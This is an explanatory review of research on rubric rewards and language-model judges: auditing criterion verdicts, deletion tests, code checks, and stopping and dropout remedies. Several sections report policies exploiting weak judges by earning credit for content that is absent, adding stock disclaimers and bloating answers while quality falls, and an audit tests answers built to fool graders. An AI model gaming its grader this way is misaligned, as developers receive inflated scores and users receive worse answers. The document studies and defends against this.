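In the second stage, the judge receives the checklist and the essay, which is divided into numbered sentences and paragraphs. It scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes its evidence, citing the sentence or paragraph. A program checks that each quote appears there word for word. RULERS then adds up the scores under each heading and converts the total to the human scale. If a heading has five items and the judge gives 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 6 out of 10, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

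The third stage calibrates the result to human grading. RULERS fits a regression to 200 human-graded essays to predict a score from the four headings and other signals, including essay length and the judge's confidence. It then adjusts the predictions so that high and low scores are about as common as among the human grades.

One of the paper's examples is a pupil's essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent volunteers overseas after the Second World War. The judge marked the essay as clearly taking a position, and quoted "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys". It gave partial credit for spelling and grammar, and quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime". An auditor can check both decisions against the quotations in seconds.

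Other decisions are harder to check. For the item "Orders reasons in a coherent progression", the judge gave partial credit and quoted the pupil's statement that people should join "for a few different reasons". The program accepted the quote because it was in the essay, but the quote doesn't show how the pupil ordered the reasons. All eight pieces of evidence in the example passed this check. Hong and colleagues define auditability as the share of evidence that passes, so a judge that always quoted real but irrelevant sentences would get a perfect score. Quotes also help little when the judge decides that something is absent, since the auditor has to read the whole essay to confirm that.

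The final grade is harder to trace than the checklist. The four headings received 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.5, and the regression turned this into a 4, the grade that the human readers gave. An auditor with the saved coefficients could repeat the calculation. But explaining to a pupil why the grade rose from 3.5 to 4 would require describing a formula that includes the length of the essay.

### Does the evidence improve the scores?

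Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two sets of essays, on summaries, and on short texts written from structured data. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts a two-grade disagreement four times as much as a one-grade disagreement. RULERS did better than four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. The other methods had no calibration in that comparison, so the researchers also tested them with calibration added. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

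| Dataset | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | Simple checklist, calibrated | RULERS | RULERS without cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Texts from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Calibration doesn't explain RULERS's large lead on essays, but on summaries the difference between RULERS and a calibrated checklist is well within the margin of error. RULERS also had an advantage in this test because its regression could use length and confidence, while the other methods supplied only final scores. Human readers often give longer essays higher marks, so length might account for part of the lead on essays. The ablations, which each removed one stage, don't test this.

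Removing the cited evidence lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, letting the judge interpret the original rubric afresh each time lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07, and removing the final adjustment to the human grades lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11. The full system had higher agreement in all twelve comparisons, but most of the differences are small compared with their standard errors. The evidence may improve accuracy slightly, but the better reason to collect it is that people can check it.

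The locked checklist made RULERS less sensitive to rewording the rubric or reversing the order of its criteria, but it is only one of several checklists the model might have written. When Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times, the number of items that needed a sentence quote varied widely for summaries, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking prevents later changes to the checklist, but it is not evidence that the rubric's author would have chosen that version. An expert should probably approve the checklist before the system locks it, a step that RULERS's three stages don't include.

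### When the judge sees only the evidence

Singh tested whether evidence that is good enough for an auditor is also good enough for the judge, using 1,500 pairs of answers with available human preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose the better answer in each pair under each of four procedures, with the answers in both orders, making 24,000 judgments in total.

In standard judging, the model read both answers and chose one. In structured judging, it also had to list criteria and exact evidence in the same call. With an "evidence lock", the model extracted evidence in one call without choosing a winner, then chose in a second call using only that evidence. With a "pointwise lock", it assessed each answer in a separate call, then compared the assessments in a third call without access to the answers.

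| Procedure | Claude's agreement with people | GPT-5's agreement with people | Tokens Claude wrote per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Asking the judge for evidence made almost no difference to accuracy. Restricting the judge to stored evidence lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with structured judging. Verdicts also changed more often when the answers swapped places, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5. The restriction did worse than standard judging for both models on all three datasets.

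Details seem to have been missing from the stored evidence more often than they were made up. Another model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons people had given. The explanations included people's deciding criterion 73.4% of the time under standard judging and 65.2% of the time with the evidence lock, while unsupported claims stayed at about 2%. Nobody validated the model's labels, but they are consistent with the drop in agreement. If the extracted evidence omits a weakness in answer A, the final judge can't find it.

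These results are compatible with those for RULERS, which locks the checklist but not the evidence. Its judge has the whole essay when it makes each decision, which resembles the structured judging that showed no loss in Singh's experiment. However, the final regression in RULERS doesn't use the essay, so it can't correct a decision in which the judge overlooked a good paragraph. One study compared grades and the other compared preferences between pairs, so neither confirms the other's gains or losses.

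Singh cautions that the evidence lock combines several changes, including an extra call and the removal of the original answers, and that the experiment can't separate their effects. Missing information is a plausible but unproven explanation. In practice, the final judge should see both the evidence and the answers. Human auditors should too, because an auditor who sees only the quotes can't notice what they leave out.

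The evidence lock has one advantage for an audit. The final call doesn't receive the answers, so they can influence it only through the stored evidence. A developer could therefore use that call to check the record and leave the verdict to a judge with full access. If their results differed, the record might be missing something, and a person could review the case.

### Would the verdict survive without the content?

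Deleting the relevant part of an answer is a more direct way to find out what a verdict depends on. Fan and Yoon (2026) did this in *MetaRubric* with 1,000 answers from training that had received credit. For each answer, GPT-5.5 removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. In a control version, it removed generic statements and kept the required content. The judges used in training then graded both versions with their original instructions.

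After GPT-5.5 deleted the required content, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, where a perfect judge would have given none. In the control version, they kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit, where a perfect judge would have kept all of it. The judges did react to the missing content, but in most cases a readable justification for the original verdict would have cited words that the verdict didn't depend on.

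Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives full credit to a reply that says only that guidelines differ between regions. They attribute such errors both to loosely written criteria and to judges that give credit for content missing from the reply. The deletion test doesn't distinguish between these two causes, so someone has to read the criterion before attributing the error to the judge.

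In GRPO, one such mistake can reverse the training signal for several answers. Suppose the judge in the fever example wrongly credits answer C with sending the user to emergency care. C's reward rises from 9/14 to 14/14, and its advantage rises from 0.10 to 1.18, the highest in the group. The advantage of answer B, which does send the user to hospital, falls from 0.10 to −0.29. Training then discourages B, even though it might save the user's life, and reinforces C, which leaves the user at home.

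### Deletion as a routine audit

A developer could run the deletion test before training and repeat it whenever the judge or its instructions change. The developer first samples criteria that the judge marked "met", with extra examples of those that carry the most points or can veto an answer. An editor, human or model, then makes the two versions of each answer. A person should check some of the edits, because the judge is right to keep giving credit if a model editor leaves the required content in another paragraph. The original judge then grades both versions with the same instructions.

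Auditors should report results separately for each important criterion or type of criterion. A judge might reliably notice a missing dose but give credit for emergency advice to any reply that says "seek help if you are worried", and an average would hide this. With 100 credited answers, a retention rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a problem as large as the one Fan and Yoon found.

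Their test covers only credit the judge has already given. To find good content the judge overlooks, the editor can add required content to an answer that lacks it and see whether the verdict changes. For negative criteria, the editor can insert the forbidden content, such as a recommendation to treat a stiff neck with herbal tea, and check that the answer loses points.

Fan and Yoon also propose changes to grading. For each criterion, their judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three scores. Removing these checks, together with a related limit on unsupported claims, lowered the trained model's results by 1.22 points on a medical benchmark and 2.59 on a dental one, with one training run per version. But the same judge gives all three scores, so if it wrongly credits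 an answer with asking about the patient's location, it might also report that the question is present.

Another part of their method doesn't rely on that judge. A small model reads the reply and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the reply should contain. The researchers kept only questions that this model couldn't answer without the text. If the model can't work out how often the patient needs a checkup, that information is probably missing from the reply. This works for facts, but wouldn't show whether the reply was kind or easy to follow.

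### Criteria that code can check

Some criteria need much less judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each rubric into criteria that code can check and criteria that need a judge. They trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics written by other models, not experts.

If a criterion requires a particular time, number or position in an image, a language model extracts that value from the answer, and a program then compares it with the correct value. The model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't copy the correct value by mistake or solve the problem itself. For other criteria, such as whether an explanation has the same meaning as a reference text, a judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

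Yu and colleagues allow code to check only a value that appears in the answer. A developer can't ask a model whether the answer "correctly describes the man in the red hat" and then count testing whether the model returned "true" as a code check, because the model would have made the whole judgment.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards correct final answers. On three sets of training data, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1, and from 77.4 to 78.2. The new method also weighted and combined the criteria differently, so these gains don't show how much the code checks contributed.

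In a separate, more informative audit, researchers graded 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones and measured how often the faulty ones received undeserved credit.

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without code checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
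| With correct values visible to the extractor | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

The last four columns show undeserved credit, so lower numbers are better. The three methods look almost identical on ordinary answers, so an audit that used only those answers would have missed the difference. Hiding the correct values helped about as much as using code.

Code checks still depend on the model that extracts the value to be checked from the answer. In the full method, plausible wrong answers received undeserved credit on 3.2% of the code-checked criteria and 8.7% of the judged ones. Answers designed to fool the grader received it more often on code-checked criteria (21.4%) than on judged ones (13.7%). An auditor therefore needs the extracted value as well as the code. If the program received "14:30" but the answer never gives a time, rerunning the program would repeat the mistake.

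About 61% of the criteria in Yu and colleagues' data for training the grader used code. The share would probably be lower in a medical rubric. A program can check whether a reply gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 4 grams, but it can't easily check whether the reply sends the user to emergency care, because a search for "emergency" would also give credit to "this is not an emergency".

### Does a traceable score cost accuracy?

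A separate verdict for each criterion is easier to audit than one overall grade, but the overall grade may be closer to what experts would give. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of grading with language models. It recommends the "single rubric" method, in which the model receives the entire expert rubric and scoring scale in one call and returns one score.

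The report's headline result is that this method reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker grading models. Those models also used the single-rubric method, so the reduction doesn't show that one overall score is better than separate verdicts. The fuller results compare the single-rubric method with a "list-of-items" method, in which the model answers yes or no for each item in a separate call and the verdicts are added up. Most training rubrics work in a similar way. The table gives the average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale, on questions about biology and on records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

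| Grading model | Biology, one score | Biology, separate items | DNA orders, one score | DNA orders, separate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

One overall score was more accurate than separate item scores for every model on the DNA orders. On the biology questions, scoring items separately helped the three weaker models, perhaps because they struggled with up to 22 requirements at once. Many of these differences are uncertain because there were only 48 biology questions. All five models are now old, and none reasons at length before answering, so the comparison should be repeated with current models.

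For GPT-4.1, separate verdicts increased the error by 2.4 points in biology and 4.8 points on the DNA orders. An evaluator who only wants a total might reasonably avoid separate verdicts, but the extra error could be worth accepting for an audit.

An accurate total can hide incorrect verdicts. If a judge wrongly credits an answer with asking about a rash and overlooks its equally weighted warning about a drug, the errors cancel and the total is still correct. The RAND comparison would count this as a perfect grade, but the auditor would find two mistakes.

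*RubricEval* (2026) tests individual verdicts with 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether an answer follows a particular part of its instructions. On the hard subset, GPT-4o scored 55.97%. Many published rubric scores came from judges of about that quality, though GPT-4o is no longer a strong model and hard cases aren't typical. Checking one criterion at a time was more accurate than checking the whole list at once. Asking the judge to reason explicitly also helped, and the two together reduced the differences between judges.

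This is consistent with the RAND result, because *RubricEval* compares ways of reaching separate verdicts, while RAND measures how close the total is to an expert's. A developer could use both tests on the same judge, since an accurate total is enough for ranking models but not for explaining why an answer lost points.

### Who approved the criterion?

Even if every verdict is correct, the auditor may disagree with a criterion and want to ask someone about it. The sample checklist from RULERS has a version number and a hash, but no author. The auditor can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the file since the system saved it, but not to find out whether a teacher ever approved the 20 items that the model wrote from the teacher's rubric.

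The record should show who approved the wording that the judge actually used, and preferably why, as in the written justifications that ProfBench required. A name on the original rubric isn't enough if a model has since split or reworded the criteria.

A reviewer's approval also doesn't guarantee that a rubric will produce accurate scores. In another of RAND's methods, a model broke expert rubrics into smaller criteria, and a person who reviewed their wording and weights found nothing to change. On a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error with these criteria was 23.5% of the scale, compared with 9.8% when it used the original rubric to give one score. The team found the problem only by comparing the grades with those of human experts.

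## Does training on a rubric improve the model or only its score?

Training on a rubric nearly always raises a model's score on that rubric. To find out whether the answers also improved, someone has to grade them another way. The studies that report gains differ a good deal in who did that grading.

### Who graded the gains?

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most striking improvements. The team, based mainly at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, collected about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction-following. Language models wrote all the rubrics. Several models drafted criteria while referring to a sample answer, another step merged the drafts, and a final step compared two of the best answers to find stricter criteria. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each.

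The team then trained Qwen3-14B in two stages. The model first learned to imitate the best-scoring of six GPT-5.1 answers to each prompt, then went through reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, slightly above the 67.2 the team quotes for GPT-5.

This gain looks larger than it is because the starting score of 22.8 belongs to the base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. A smaller base model rose from 0.1 to 65.1, though it surely knew some medicine at the start. The developer's own chat version of Qwen3-14B scored 46.7 with extended reasoning switched off, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 23 points. Imitating GPT-5.1 wasn't essential, since reinforcement learning alone reached 66.2. Most of the elaborate rubric-writing wasn't essential either, since rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single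 step led to a score of 60.9.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a language model grades answers against them. Li and colleagues had people grade 940 criteria to help check possible judges, but that doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained model's answers. Better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, where longer answers get no extra credit. The trained model got 58.5% right, compared with 51.1% for the developer's chat version.

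Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did ask people. The team, from Meta and several universities, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. One language model extracted a research goal and draft criteria from each published paper, and another chose the ten best criteria. The judge was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from before this training. It was given the criteria, but the model being trained was not. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. A plan longer than 750 words lost points equal to a perfect rubric score.

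Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 5.3 points, and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the untrained model's. Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because if each expert had independently picked the trained model 70% of the time, all three would have agreed on it for about 34 of the 100 goals and on the untrained model for about 3.

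The experts found the trained model's plans sounder but less practical. The plans won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear they were to carry out, and 36.4% on feasibility. Goel and colleagues suspect that their judge was bad at assessing cost. During training, the plans' cost-efficiency scores rose with the training judge but fell with Claude Sonnet 4, which the team used as a stronger check. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps. The team kept the version from step 100, so the experts rated a model whose training had stopped before the problem grew.

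In medicine and other sciences, only language models graded the plans. Their grades also showed improvements, but on the machine-learning plans the models' majority vote had a kappa of just 0.297 with the experts' consensus.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used a more direct measure in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite a user's question so that a search system finds the right passage. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the names and dates in the question. A language model scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The reward combined these scores with a measure of the search results.

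The test was how often a passage containing the known answer appeared among the first three results, on about 9,000 questions.

| Training reward | Answer in first three results | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | 71.9% | – |
| Answer found or not found | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

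The headline improvement of "up to 6%" is the six-point difference between the second and last rows. The second row is a model trained with the yes/no reward, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Compared with leaving the question unchanged, the gain is 2.1 points.

The last column shows the share of groups that GRPO could learn from. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of finding the answer, all eight in a group will fail 43% of the time, and with a yes/no reward every advantage is then zero. A graded search score mostly fixed this without improving the searches. Adding the rubric improved the searches but hardly changed the share of useful groups, so the experts' criteria seem to have helped because of what they rewarded.

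The questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection with known answers, and the search part of the reward relied on those answers. That makes the evaluation fairly trustworthy, but the experiment didn't test the method in finance, where the team hopes to use it and where an answer key is often missing.

### Watching a policy exploit its judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the gap between score and quality during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics from RubricHub, with about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts. A reference panel that was not used in training, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

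The researchers looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked "met" but hadn't marked "met" 25 steps earlier. They measured how many of these the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
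| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred in larger policies. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate covers only criteria the judge newly credited, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was undeserved. It can also rise without the policy learning new ways to exploit the judge. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel rejects 39 of them. Later, the judge newly credits only 60 and the panel again rejects 39. The rate has risen from 39% to 65% because the policy is making fewer real improvements, while the number of rejections is the same.

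Other measurements do show harm. In medicine, training with the weak judge raised the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts from 0.25 to 0.38, but that reward then fell to 0.36 while the training judge's scores kept rising. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this drop erased 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

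Even the model trained with the weak judge finished well above its starting score of 0.214, so the training had both improved the model and inflated its score. Li and colleagues reported a similar result. Their model reached 60.3 on HealthBench when trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 66.2 when trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

The results for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because the panel checking it is not clearly more accurate. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, the judge had a macro-F1 of 80.2 and the panel members had between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's own mistakes, although a credit counted as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

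GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in the same test, only about four points lower, but gave about seven times as many rejected credits in training. The test used answers by GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy these judges. As in Yu and colleagues' audit, a test on ordinary answers did not show how easily the judge could be exploited.

### Knowing when to stop

Running a panel of three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't need one. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write answers. They then calculated how likely the policy was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. If training works, these answers should become more likely, because the policy is learning to answer as it would if it knew the criteria.

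This measure, called the self-internalization gap, peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs. The training judge's score did not reveal this peak, since under the weak judge it kept rising almost to the end. The benefit of stopping at the right time was modest, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while following the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

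In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical model's answers an average reward of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. After training, the model never scored above 0.38 without seeing it. Some of the difference must come from copying, because many criteria contain the fact they ask for. But the untrained model could also write much of what the rubric rewarded once it had seen the criteria, so training may mainly teach it which points to include.

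### What the judge's mistakes say about wording

GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. Each group's share was similar for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The examples below are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Names the drug and its maximum daily dose" earns credit without a dose | Make it two criteria |
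| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Tells the user not to wait until morning" earns credit for "this can get worse quickly" | Add "a general warning does not count" |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | "Asks about confusion or rash" earns credit for "any other symptoms?" | "Asks about confusion or rash by name" |

Most mistakes in the first row involved a criterion that joined two requirements with "and", which is a good practical reason for the rule that a criterion should ask for only one thing. Under the judge's instructions, an answer also didn't need to contain everything on a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". A physician who writes "lists warning signs, including confusion and seizures" may want both, but the judge would accept one.

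Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether better wording reduces the mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that longer wording can backfire, so a developer could run the deletion test on both versions before training.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the policy can raise its score in ways the rubric's author wouldn't want, by meeting the listed criteria while neglecting qualities the rubric leaves out.

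Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model with the final version trained under the strong judge, on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

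| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The researchers trace this to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. A *presence-based* criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. An *absence-based* criterion concerns things the answer should avoid, such as invented eligibility rules. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%.

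Some imbalance is natural, because a physician can list ten facts a reply should include but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say. In this case, Li and colleagues had also left negative criteria out of RubricHub's training reward because judges handled them badly. Their model scored 66.2 on HealthBench without them and 63.2 with them. Leaving them out was sensible given those scores, but 76.1% of HealthBench's weight is presence-based, so its score may be only a weak indicator of bloated answers.

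During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can earn those points by adding "consult a healthcare provider" to any reply, even if this doesn't make the reply safer.

Answers also became almost three times as long. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more factual claims and more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly varied. This makes the fall in factual correctness less alarming, because the rating scale counted errors. An answer with one or two minor errors earned 5 points and one with three or four earned 3, so a longer answer could lose points even if its claims were as reliable as before.

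In the comparison "without the rubric", the models still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These preferences are reasonable, and many doctors would share them, but including them in the prompt partly determined the result. No doctors read the answers. It would be much more convincing to have physicians choose between the two models' replies, with no instructions about length.

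The effect was milder on HealthBench. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of prompts, excluding ties. HealthBench gives more weight to absence-based criteria, which fits the explanation, but its prompts are also different, and the trained answers were only 1.7 times as long as the untrained ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on the cause correlational because they didn't train one model on a presence-heavy rubric and another on a balanced version of it. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed. Their reference standard consists entirely of language models. For the next experiments, they suggest changing the weights, adding specific negative criteria or revising the rubric during training. Their main conclusion agrees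 with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which a weighted sum raised coverage while halving appropriateness.

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells expert-written training data and also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*. Scale AI researchers also helped develop both remedies discussed below. The company stands to gain if developers decide that cheap rubrics aren't good enough, though neither remedy requires buying data from experts.

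### Criteria that separate excellent from good

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's mistakes matter most among the best answers. Their starting point is a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

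The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, training increases the probability of an answer with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0.5, by a factor of about 148. If the untrained model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of answers with rewards above 0.9 will rise from 10% to about 63%. Errors in ranking those top answers will therefore affect most of what the trained model writes, while errors in ranking bad answers will hardly matter.

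A rubric written from the prompt alone often can't separate two very good answers, because both meet every criterion. Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring answers in a collection and add or refine criteria to distinguish them. They then rescore the collection and repeat. In one medical example, two answers were tied, but only one said that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so the new criterion required that statement.

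They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on several versions of the rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model that reasons before answering.

| Rubric | Wins in health | HealthBench | Wins in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
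| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and decided the wins. The team did this on purpose, so that differences in preference between the rubric's author and the grader wouldn't affect the comparison. But the wins therefore mainly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores, which are more independent, also rose, but by less.

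The refined rubrics were still poor at their intended task. On pairs of answers from the stronger model, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the final refined rubrics 47.9%, counting ties as wrong. With longer training, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

They may also do little about the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The urgent-imaging criterion is presence-based. Zhang and colleagues had a model sort the changes to their health rubrics. The most common type, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications, while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. RubricHub had already compared excellent answers in a similar way, and a policy trained on its rubrics still produced the bloated replies described above.

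### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change which criteria count without changing their wording. At each training step, they randomly remove some of a prompt's criteria before calculating the reward, always keeping at least three. They score every answer in the group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls.

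They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on two other benchmarks. The table gives the scores Claude assigned to the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
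| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Late in training, dropout improved the score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. A 4-billion-parameter model gained up to 3 points in medicine. Removing 60% of the criteria scored slightly lower than removing none. Each setting had only one training run, so the differences of a point or two in medicine could be due to chance.

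All the versions still got worse after their peaks. Training without dropout and stopping at the right moment would have given a science score of 67.5, ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a stronger judge to show when to stop.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that they call an intuition rather than an established mechanism. Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points. But the single-criterion lead is either 5 or 0, while the broad lead is between 1 and 4 points in 94% of draws. The model should learn more slowly from the more variable lead, which is the kind produced by a trick that satisfies one criterion.

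An answer whose main virtue is sending a meningitis patient to hospital loses its advantage when a draw leaves out the emergency care criterion. In the fever example, answer B beats answer C only on that criterion, so C wins every draw without it. A developer might want to keep such criteria in every draw.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can still reward a trick when the other is absent. With 50% dropout, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised Claude's scores further in both fields and at every model size.

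They also tested the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. This averaged 27.0 late in medical training, compared with 28.2 without any adjustment. They suspect that these are often the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. This is a reason for caution about any method that favours informative criteria, although Yazdani and colleagues' version works differently.

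Length may explain part of the decline in science, where late in training every answer from the policy trained without dropout reached the maximum length. Goel and colleagues imposed the 750-word limit because their research plans had also grown longer in early experiments. Experts preferred the trained model's plans, even though its judge was only a copy of the untrained model. But the experts didn't rate plans from a version trained without the limit, so the limit's effect on their preference is unknown. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training for shorter answers did little to improve appropriateness.

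## What happens to training when the rubric changes?

Suppose the physician who wrote the fever rubric decides that sending the user to emergency care should count for more, and raises that criterion's weight from 5 to 8. The other three criteria, the judge and the four answers stay the same. The total weight rises from 14 to 17.

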